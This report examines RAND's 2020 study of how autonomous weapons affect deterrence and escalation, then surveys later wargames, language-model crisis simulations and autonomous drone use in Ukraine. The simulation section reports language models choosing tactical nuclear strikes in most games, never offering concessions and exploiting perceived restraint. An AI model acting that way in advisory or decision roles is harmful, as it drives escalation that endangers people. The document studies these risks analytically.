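# RAND's "Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines" (2020) and the Military AI That Followed

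## The 2020 report: its wargame and what it expected

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* examines how artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons could change how states deter one another and how conflicts between them escalate. RAND, an American non-profit research institute, published it in 2020. Its nine authors are Yuna Huh Wong (first author), Sebastian Joon Bae, Robert W. Button, Aaron B. Frank, Benjamin N. Harris, Burgess Laird, Osonde A. Osoba, Randall Steeb and John Yurchak. RAND calls the study exploratory and limits it to conventional crises and conflicts, those below the nuclear level.

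Wong's team had little real fighting to learn from. In a December 2020 article on the study, Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation noted that neither the United States nor China had yet stationed thinking machines forward in large numbers. The team drew on a wargame, an exercise in which people play the sides of a conflict and their choices shape what happens next.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An uncrewed system (RAND writes "unmanned") is any vehicle or weapon with no people aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or software does. Some of the study's claims are about having no crew aboard, and others are about having no human make the decision. A remotely piloted drone is relevant only to the claims about having no crew aboard.

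### Deterrence and escalation

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected consequences too severe. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, it works only if the opponent is rational and the defender can impose those consequences and make its intentions credible. Credibility depends on signalling, which means using actions or words to show an opponent resolve, restraint or willingness to stop. A signal succeeds only if the other side reads it as the sender meant it.

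Deterring an attack on an ally, known as extended deterrence, is harder than deterring an attack on oneself because both the ally and the opponent have to believe the promise to defend. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) cites the political scientist Glenn Snyder, who compared troops stationed abroad to a plate-glass window that an attacker must shatter. The United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin in 1961 on that logic. The brigade mattered less for its ability to fight the Soviet army than because an attack on it would kill Americans. A garrison of machines puts no American lives at risk, so it matters to an ally whether the ships offshore have crews.

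Crisis stability is the degree to which rivals in a confrontation can avoid war without either feeling pressed to strike first. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a RAND commentary on the United States and Russia by Laird, one of the report's nine authors, described how autonomous weapons might erode that stability. A state facing weapons that can decide at machine speed, faster than people can review or stop each step, has reason to fear a sudden and crippling blow. It then has less time to think and a motive to fire before its own forces are destroyed. The commentary also forecast that Moscow would not try to match American autonomy.

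Conflicts can also escalate without anyone wanting them to. Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately and the other sees an escalation that the first didn't intend. For example, a navy might sink an empty cargo ship, assuming nobody will much mind, and the owner might respond with force. Escalation is accidental when it results from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or air-defence software mistaking an airliner for a missile and firing. Better engineering helps with accidents, but it does much less about a weapon that works exactly as designed and still alarms the enemy. RAND reports this inadvertent kind of escalation from its wargame.

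### The wargame

Wong described the wargame's set-up in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In an imagined future, China is the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four have AI and autonomous systems. The team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would cause conflicts to escalate just as fast.

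Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. Specialists usually describe the options by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", a person makes the final decision. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With the human "out of the loop", the machine decides alone.

In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the wargame, China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central decision-support system (software that proposes or ranks options for people to approve). The attack did little harm because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences on fully autonomous settings, while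 China only watched.

On the advice of its AI, China next sent a single destroyer to blockade a Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China then hardened its position and began unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in harbour. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank during these operations. Japan and the United States sent out submarine-hunting forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first human deaths of the game. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets near the Senkakus, which took damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory and the game ended there, although the American side said it would have considered striking Chinese carriers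 next.

Wong recalled in the RAND interview that, before the wargame began, the team had speculated about a world in which robots destroy only each other and nobody cares or notices. The sinking of the submarine ended that possibility, and Wong said it "was a different game after that".

### What the team took from the game

RAND's summary lists four insights from the play, one of which is that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits the moves in the game, where China sank a cargo ship and shot down aircraft, which may have looked low-risk because nobody was aboard. A crew deters attacks by making them riskier for the attacker. But if an attack happens anyway, the presence of a crew can make the fight worse, as the missile salvo after the attack on the submarine showed.

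RAND also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. This is compatible with the previous point, because an ally may judge commitment by whether the United States has sent forces at all, while an opponent may judge risk by whether an attack would kill anyone. An uncrewed fleet could therefore reassure Japan while making China more willing to attack. Among its wider implications, RAND says that such systems could affect extended deterrence and the American ability to assure allies.

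The players also changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve and commitment. Deterrence theory has long held that a threat is more credible when the leader making it has less room to back down, as when a machine controls the trigger. Sacks examines when such a signal should succeed, using the example of a naval blockade by autonomous weapons with a fixed line that no ship may cross. If the weapons behave predictably and the opponent knows it, both sides understand what will happen if a ship crosses the line, and the situation is fairly stable. If the opponent wrongly believes the weapons are reliable, the blockade is a bluff that works until someone tests it. If the weapons are reliable but secret, the opponent has to guess how they will behave. If they are neither reliable nor understood, both sides have to guess. Sacks concludes that open testing would serve deterrence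 better than secrecy, though that is a lot to ask of a military that wants to protect its technology.

In the game, Japan and the United States switched their missile defences to full autonomy as a signal, but this had no visible effect, and China only watched the exercise. The episode shows that players used the setting to send a signal, but leaves open whether opponents would notice such a change or could verify it from outside.

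The last and best-known result is that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, which RAND states more flatly than anything else on the list. The recorded moves support it less directly than one would expect. No step in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's sequence visibly depends on reaction time. The foundation says the game escalated because nobody could tell what the machines' behaviour meant and players felt little reluctance to attack something with no one inside. In the RAND interview, Wong says the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage", which covers surprise as well as speed. The game is good evidence of escalation that the players did not foresee, but weaker evidence that speed alone caused it.

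### Mixed forces and misread signals

Wong and colleagues also argued that the mix of people and machines on each side affects how a conflict escalates, both in who makes the decisions and in who is on the battlefield. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the argument, the safer arrangement has people deciding and mostly machines in the field, because people can stop to reconsider and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. The dangerous arrangement has machines deciding and people in the line of fire, which makes miscalculation more likely and its consequences worse.

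In the game, Japan and the United States were close to the safer arrangement and China to the dangerous one. The allies' caution gave China the initiative, and China largely chose when to escalate. If this holds more generally, it is bad news, because a military that sees its careful procedures giving a faster opponent the lead will want to loosen them.

There are reasons not to read too much into the contrast. The scenario also cast China as the power trying to impose its will, so one cannot tell how much of its behaviour came from that role and how much from its reliance on machines. The allies had people making the decisions and still took the first human lives, so having a human in the loop did not prevent someone from choosing that step.

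The study's other broad claim is that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals of de-escalation. Laird explains how this could happen in a RAND commentary. If one side eased off its attacks to show restraint or make room for talks, a human commander might wonder why, but software built to exploit every tactical opportunity would register a weaker enemy and press harder. The software could also mistake a show of resolve for preparation for an imminent attack.

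Deterrence used to involve only people trying to understand other people. With machines on both sides, people must also interpret the enemy's machines and their own, and the machines must respond to people and to each other. The one-destroyer blockade shows people failing to make sense of a machine's choice, rather than a machine missing an offer to stop. Sacks cites the study as evidence that the wargame demonstrated the machines' weakness with signals, but RAND lists that claim as a "likely" implication rather than an insight from the wargame, so it is best treated as a plausible prediction.

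### Why speed and the mix matter: an illustration

In an example with invented numbers, two sides take turns responding to each other's moves. An automated system responds in 10 seconds and a human commander in 10 minutes. Political leaders need 30 minutes to learn of the clash, confer and intervene.

If an automated side takes 10 seconds per move and a human commander takes 10 minutes, two automated sides make about 180 moves in the half hour before leaders can act. An automated side and a human commander make about 6 moves between them, and two human commanders make about 3.

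If each move independently has a 1 per cent chance of looking like a serious escalation to the other side, the chance of at least one such misreading in *n* moves is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That comes to about 3 per cent for two human sides, 6 per cent for the mixed pair and 84 per cent for two automated sides. The risk rises only because the sides make more moves before anyone can call a halt.

Most of the jump comes when the second side automates, because until then the slower side sets the pace. This assumes that the sides take turns. A machine that did not wait for a reply could act 180 times against a human opponent, and the mixed pair would lose most of its advantage. The example also assumes that machines and people have the same error rate and that the half hour is fixed. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept that autonomy could shorten the time for decisions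 in conventional war, but suggest it could also give leaders more time, for instance by making military communications harder to disrupt. If automation got reliable information to leaders in 5 minutes, two automated sides would still make 30 moves before leaders could act, but that is a sixth of the original figure.

### What one game can show

A single wargame can show that a sequence of events is possible. In this one, players making choices that seemed reasonable at the time went from a failed blockade of one port to a missile attack on a fleet. Wargames are also useful for finding possibilities that people have not thought of. In the RAND interview, Wong cites the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that no one, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them.

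A single game cannot show how likely its path to escalation is. This one could have escalated even if such crises do so only one time in twenty. Other players might have ignored the cargo ship. To learn whether autonomy caused the escalation, someone would have to run the same crisis many times, with and without it. The later controlled games in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* instead varied how much players knew about a rival power's use of AI. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues for wargames built like experiments, with controlled variables and many runs.

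Wong and colleagues gave no probabilities or dates, and their recommendations suggest that they thought they had found a problem but had not yet measured it. They called for further work on deterrence theory that takes AI into account, for militaries to evaluate the escalatory potential of new systems and operating concepts, and for wargames of additional scenarios at the operational and strategic levels. They considered this work urgent because they judged that planning had already fallen behind the technology, and that decision-makers should think about these dangers before the systems meet in a conflict.

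Most of the study's claims are about what "may" or "could" happen, which makes them hard to refute. The list below restates them more firmly, so that evidence can support or contradict them. This report, not Wong and colleagues, supplies the tests.

1. Crewed systems deter better than uncrewed ones. Evidence for this would be opponents who attack uncrewed platforms but spare crewed ones in similar circumstances. It would count against it if they attacked both equally readily.
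2. Replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones does not look like a weaker commitment. This gains support if allies and opponents judge a promise of defence much the same after the change. It loses support if allies start looking for other guarantees, or opponents begin to probe.
3. States use autonomy settings to signal resolve. A government that openly switched its weapons to a more autonomous mode during a crisis would count in favour, all the more if the opponent changed course. Settings that stay secret, or that opponents cannot detect, would count against.
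4. The speed of autonomous systems leads to inadvertent escalation. The clearest support would be a clash in which automated exchanges outran the people in charge and one side took as a step up something the other had not meant that way. Repeated encounters between automated forces that stayed contained would weaken the claim, as would finding that slower forces escalate just as often.
5. Escalation is most likely where machines decide and people are in the line of fire, and least likely where people decide and machines do the fighting. To support this, comparable crises would have to differ in the predicted direction when only the mix changed. If they did not, or if human decision-makers escalated more freely because they had only machines to lose, the claim would be in trouble.
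6. Machines are worse than people at understanding signals, especially de-escalation. Systems that kept attacking through a pause that human officers recognised as an offer would bear this out. Systems that recognised such offers as reliably as officers do would count against it.
7. Widespread autonomy makes crises less stable. One would look for leaders who strike early, or prepare to, because they fear an automated attack. Leaders who wait longer because automation has given them better information or safer forces would be evidence the other way.
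8. Past cases in which automated systems engaged friendly or civilian targets offer a guide to the failures of more advanced ones. The guide is a good one if newer systems fail in recognisably similar ways, and a poor one if their errors are rare or of a different kind.

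## Later wargames and experiments on the same claims

Studies published since 2020 provide decent evidence on how officers react to losing a machine rather than a crew, a little on what people do after a machine's mistake, and a growing amount on how language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) behave in simulated crises. None of the experiments below ran the same crisis with both fast and slow weapons, so the evidence for the claim about speed is roughly what it was after the 2020 game.

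### Does a rival's AI make people escalate?

CSIS, a Washington research institute, ran its games in 2023 because it thought warnings about AI and war lacked sufficient evidence. It said they rested on literature reviews, alternative scenarios and illustrative wargames not designed to evaluate strategy. One such warning was that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause inadvertent escalation. The criticism also applies to RAND's 2020 game.

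The 29 players in the CSIS games each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose treaty ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS split them at random into two groups and gave both the same briefing, apart from the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, and that the two sides were about level. The other knew that Purple had such systems but not how good they were or how Purple used them. Purple's moves followed a script that grew more violent whatever the players did. It went from a crisis to a limited missile strike that killed four Green advisers, then to mass conventional strikes on targets including Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases.

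In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or how forceful those responses were. They also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. CSIS concluded that this goes against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

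That goes further than the design supports. Both groups faced a rival with AI, and there was no "no AI" group, which CSIS lists among the improvements it would like to see. The sample was also small, with 14 players in one group and 15 in the other. If 30 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other had been inclined to escalate, a comparison of that size would have missed the difference more often than not.

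One result reached statistical significance. In the third round, after the mass strikes, players who did not know the level of Purple's AI chose more aggressive conventional responses than players who did. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", using greater force to compensate for what they did not know. This may be a false positive, since CSIS reports about six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one. But the first-round choices lean the same way. Players who knew Purple's AI level chose the mildest signals ten times, against four in the other group, while players who did not know it put 60 per cent of their choices at a middling level of force, against 36 per cent. If the effect is real, secrecy about military AI itself contributes to escalation, which fits Sacks's argument for open testing.

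The speed of the weapons never varied. Some players wanted to attack Purple's decision-making systems to slow the crisis down and give people a chance to respond, so they were clearly thinking about machine speed. But they had time to discuss it, and machine speed is supposed to take that time away.

### Losing a machine and losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the loss of a drone provokes less retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. The 28 participants, all with military experience, played in seven teams, each acting as an American planning cell. In the scenario, a missile from hostile Katunia brings down an American reconnaissance plane in the airspace of an ally, Dakastan. Four teams learned that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Everything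 else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, dates the games to autumn 2017, so the players knew nothing of the RAND study.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them were also ready to send troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. Several of their players worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks, but one team concluded that "we are not going to war over a Predator".

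Lin-Greenberg accepts that seven games are too few for statistical inference. But if three of the seven teams would have struck whichever kind of aircraft they lost, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers on a similar scenario, offering five responses that ranged from no action to a limited airstrike. The officers chose milder responses for a drone than for a crewed aircraft even when the pilot had been rescued, so having someone aboard matters even if nobody dies.

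RAND's suggestion that uncrewed systems deter less well is compatible with Lin-Greenberg's conclusion that drones help to limit escalation, because both follow from the owner's mild response when a drone is shot down. A state that expects a protest rather than an airstrike has less reason to hold back from shooting at a drone, and the owner's restraint afterwards keeps the clash small. Lin-Greenberg reports that in another of the wargames, leaders were indeed more willing to shoot down drones. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, summarizes the expected result as more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

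Whether that is a good trade depends on the numbers. Suppose that the loss of a crewed plane leads to war one time in ten and the loss of a drone one time in a hundred. Drones then make war less likely overall unless they lead to more than ten times as many shootdowns. Those figures are invented, and the wargames cannot supply real ones. They begin with the plane already down, so they leave out how often leaders would send machines into danger in the first place, the question behind the title of a RAND dissertation, *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*

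The restraint may also weaken as losses accumulate. Lin-Greenberg's teams lost one cheap, ageing drone, and one player joked that Katunia was "helping us out" by speeding up its retirement. In the RAND game, the losses accumulated until the allies responded by sinking a crewed submarine. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks to draw a stronger response once they begin to hurt a state's ability to operate, and expects states with small fleets to reach that point sooner.

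A 2024 exercise came closer to the kind of crisis RAND had in mind. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, and Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, set a game in the South China Sea six years in the future. In the scenario, the United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and both powers deploy large fleets of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. The game was meant to test confidence-building measures, which are agreed rules that make military encounters more predictable.

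Shugart drew a mixed lesson for *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The rules tested in the exercise could help in normal times, but one or both sides might set them aside in a full-blown crisis, because uncrewed systems offer a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A state can attack a machine to show that it is serious without yet killing anyone. Shugart's *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) calls this a potential paradox, with more confrontation and even "bloodless violence" between machines, but also a way to ease tension short of war. This agrees with Lin-Greenberg but is weaker evidence, because the exercise tested sets of rules and did not compare a crewed fleet with an uncrewed one.

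The same work casts doubt on the idea that states can signal resolve through their autonomy settings. CNAS lists whether a craft is under remote control or acting autonomously among the things a rival cannot readily verify. There is some evidence that such a signal would be powerful if a rival believed it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Horowitz and colleagues suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible. But people in an experiment can take the automation as given, while a navy watching an enemy destroyer has to decide whether to believe what the enemy says about its software.

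### After a machine's mistake

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues studied accidental killings by a machine, whereas Lin-Greenberg's players were responding to a deliberate attack. In their wargame, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played senior officials advising the American president during a crisis near Taiwan. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group, whose commander wants permission to use a new AI system that links all the ships' defences and can fire by itself.

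The researchers told some teams that the system identified threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others 95 to 99 per cent. They also varied how well the crew had trained on it. Every team read that full autonomy would make the system 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat. The teams then recommended rules for its use. In the second move, the president had switched it on regardless of their advice, and a destroyer opened fire on the militia boats, causing significant Chinese casualties.

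The teams' next moves depended on China's reaction. In one version, Beijing condemned the attack but called for calm, and its boats withdrew. In the other, it declared the seas around Taiwan to be Chinese internal waters and moved to take control of the island's airspace. Neither the accuracy of the weapon nor the training of its crew had a detectable effect on the human teams.

The more worrying result is that accuracy had no detectable effect. If a system can fire automatically, one would hope that experts would write different rules for it when it misjudges up to 30 per cent of threats than when it misjudges 5 per cent or fewer. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it probably would have detected a large one.

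The teams' earlier choices also predicted how they responded to the accident. Teams that had made aggressive choices before it had a 94 per cent chance of making aggressive choices afterwards, compared with 65 per cent for those that had started with de-escalatory ones. Both figures are less alarming than they look, because the researchers' coding, which they acknowledge is subjective, counts even gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive. The gap suggests that much of people's response to an accident comes from dispositions they already had.

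However, the players represented only the side whose weapon had misfired, and the researchers wrote the reaction of the side that had lost people. To learn whether such accidents escalate, researchers would want experts to play the Chinese side and decide whether they believed the misfire was an accident.

### Machines reading signals

RAND's prediction that machines would be worse than people at understanding signals was hard to test in 2020. Language models have since made testing easier, because researchers can have them play national leaders and read the reasons they give. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study of this kind by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, found arms-race dynamics and a tendency to escalate in several models. Those models are now several generations old, so the findings may not hold for current ones.

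Much the same applies to the models that Lamparth and colleagues ran through their Taiwan scenario, the newest of which was GPT-4o. All of them chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the human teams did, which complicates the common summary that language models are more aggressive than people. The models' choices also did not change significantly when the researchers described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath, which makes such models a poor guide to how a particular opponent will react.

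Payne's games used much more recent models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time on each turn. Each publicly announced an intention, then privately chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

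Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model picked any of the eight options for giving ground, even a minimal concession. The most conciliatory move any of them made was to return to the starting position, in about 7 per cent of choices.

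The games partly support RAND's worry about signals, but in an unexpected way. The models tracked fairly well whether an opponent did what it had announced, but their worst errors came from misreading restraint. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned to discount it. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to winning and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. This is close to what Laird had predicted. Human leaders make the same mistake, and Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison.

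League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, doubt that AI models themselves cause escalation. They staged a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the AI players set their own agendas. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were launched only after League and Dawson instructed that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They suggest that the assigned objective may cause the escalation, whereas others blame training texts full of coercive strategy.

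League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot settle the matter. Their players also wrote their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu, and either difference could be responsible. Payne's results still lend their idea some support. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, so the same model behaved differently when the situation changed. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot isolate their effect either. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

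Even if they are right, this is only limited reassurance, because a military that uses such a system in a crisis will give it the kind of objective militaries have, such as "resolve the dispute on our terms."

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the tests beyond escalation to proliferation and arms control. But nuclear games between language models are indirect evidence about RAND's 2020 claims, because RAND was writing about conventional crises, and the software that runs a ship's missile defences is different from a language model playing a president. The games are most relevant to the use of AI as an adviser to leaders.

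### Accidents or bad judgment

In 2025, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak argued that states usually manage to contain accidents, and that AI is more likely to contribute to a war by distorting human judgment than by causing an accident. None of them worked on the 2020 report, so their different view is not a retraction of it.

History broadly supports the view that states can contain military accidents. CNAS takes the risk of accidental war between the United States and China seriously, but acknowledges that few major wars have begun by accident. The experiments also support this view, up to a point. Lamparth's teams adjusted to what China did after the misfire, as containment would require, but they showed poor judgment in paying no visible attention to the weapon's reliability. Payne's games suggest that containment depends on how far a crisis has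 already escalated. Random accidents ended in all-out nuclear war only where GPT-5.2 had already chosen to escalate almost that far. States may have contained accidents in the past partly because most happened when tensions were low.

The two dangers can also work together. CNAS recalls the second Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when bad weather and false radar returns persuaded Americans that North Vietnamese boats were attacking their ships, though the attack appears never to have happened. The faulty readings reached people who were already tense, and the defence secretary, on CNAS's account, appears to have misled Congress to deepen American involvement. The United States then went to war with North Vietnam.

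## Drone warfare in Ukraine and drone incidents between rivals

Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot, and both have tried drones that pick their own targets. The latter still seem to be rare, and a person chooses the target for the great majority of other drones. The war therefore provides limited evidence about RAND's claims on machine decisions, but a good deal about why militaries hand decisions to machines.

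### How autonomous the drones are

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed him in mid-2026, says drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He also credits Ukrainian drones with about 95 per cent of Russian casualties along the front (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Both figures come from an enthusiast for drone warfare, and neither measures how many of the drones are autonomous.

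Remotely controlled weapons are easy to mistake for autonomous ones. In 2026 Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* points out that soldiers steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable operation in December 2024.

A remotely piloted drone needs no AI. The pilot watches the camera feed and steers by radio or fibre-optic cable until impact. Other drones have no pilot and fly to coordinates someone entered before launch.

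With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target and locks on, and software flies the drone over the last stretch. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes how this works in the Molniya, a Russian drone made of foam and plywood. The onboard computer follows whatever moving, high-contrast object the pilot picked out and corrects the flight path to hit it. The computer can't tell what kind of object it is following, and it continues the attack even if the radio link fails.

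This software is now ordinary equipment. All the mass-produced versions of the Molniya have it, and the cheapest reportedly cost about $300 at first. Bondar cites reports of roughly 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that costs around $50,000. On the Ukrainian side, a news account in the AI Incident Database describes a Bumblebee drone hitting a warehouse that human-piloted drones had missed. According to the account, drones with new autonomous features were used in combat daily during 2025.

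Good figures on hit rates are scarce. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports success rates "as high as 95%" for AI-assisted interceptor drones, and says interceptors now account for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills. The 95% figure is a best case from an outlet with links to the Ukrainian state. It also concerns drones that hunt other aircraft, and the right target is easier to find in an empty sky than on a street.

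The evidence for software that picks its own targets has changed quickly. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote it, told Nover, for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. By April 2026, she had concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U.

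That conclusion rests largely on what Ukrainian specialists found when they took captured V2Us apart. Drones from June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile networks, so an operator could have stayed in touch. Drones from October and November had no means of communication, but they had an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to recognise objects in a camera picture. A drone that searches for targets without a radio has to choose them itself. The parts are good evidence that no pilot was involved, but it is much less certain how well the software chooses targets.

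Ukraine has also moved partway toward autonomous drones. In May 2025 Fedorov announced the first combat use of a large drone that releases two smaller ones up to 300 kilometres behind enemy lines. There, according to a quotation in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's AI-powered mother drone sees first combat use, minister says*, the AI "independently identifies and selects targets". In July 2026 Fedorov told Kramer that Ukraine had tested a drone with no radio link in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

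An earlier case may have occurred near Bakhmut in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, has described a test there in which ten quadcopters attacked with no link to an operator. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media notes that his account is the only evidence of soldiers dying in such an attack. It also reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets. The tests suggest that the rule has exceptions or that the ministry applies it loosely.

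In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency УНН still judged in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that AI could not fully replace the operator. But Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

A pilot flying a drone by radio sends commands on one signal and receives video on another. A jammer drowns out both with noise on the same frequencies. As the drone approaches a defended target, it gets farther from its pilot and closer to the jammer, so the link tends to fail when the pilot most needs to aim.

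A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, because there is no radio signal to block. Russia was quicker than Ukraine to produce these drones in quantity, according to Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*. But the cable adds weight, which reduces the explosives the drone can carry and shortens its flight.

Terminal guidance avoids the cable. The pilot needs the link only long enough to lock on, and the drone can then fly through the jamming. The defender's natural response is to jam the link from farther away, so that the drone loses contact before the pilot has seen anything worth hitting, and to jam satellite navigation too. The drone then has to find its own way, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and when it arrives, nobody can point out a target. Coordinates may be enough to hit a building, but the drone can hit a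 truck that could be anywhere in the area only if its software chooses the target.

The last step is to remove the radio, as Russia did with the V2U. The enemy then has no signal to jam or trace back to a pilot, which matters because pilots have become prime targets.

Ukraine also has too few soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that front-line units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their intended strength, and that groups of at most 12 fighters hold stretches of 5 to 10 kilometres. An army this short of soldiers will want one operator to manage several drones, even where jamming is light.

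None of this has much to do with reaction time, which was central to RAND's argument. In the 2020 commentary for RAND, Laird did note that remotely piloted drones were vulnerable to jamming and that autonomous ones would avoid it, but listed this among the military advantages of autonomous weapons.

Jamming leads to a different danger: nobody can recall the weapon. A drone with no radio that flies 50 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour is in the air for half an hour, the time leaders needed in the earlier timing example. They could decide in time to stop the attack but have no way to recall the drone. This hardly matters between Russia and Ukraine on an ordinary day, but on the first day of a ceasefire, a drone launched before the deadline could look like a deliberate violation.

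### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian investigators and military officials told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that software had then chosen the exact target there, most likely propane tanks (*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, 2026).

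Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia was already using AI-guided Molniyas over the city in large numbers, and warned that ordinary drone detectors might miss them. Detectors that rely on radio signals have little to pick up from a drone without a pilot.

The investigators found no antennas on the drones they examined from attacks on the city, which suggested that nobody was steering them. They also found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers on board. The computer from the 6 July attack was not encrypted, and officials said it held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Kramer's newspaper, *The New York Times*, saw the debris of two other drones that had failed to explode and sent photographs to Nvidia, which confirmed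 the computer model.

The code matters most in judging whether the drone could choose its own targets, because a drone that flies to preset coordinates doesn't need an antenna either, and a Jetson Orin can do many other jobs. Nvidia could identify the computer but not the software it was running, so outsiders depend on officials of a country at war with the drone's owner for that information. Their account is detailed and fits what Bondar found in the V2U, so it is probably right, but independent specialists would have to examine the code to be sure.

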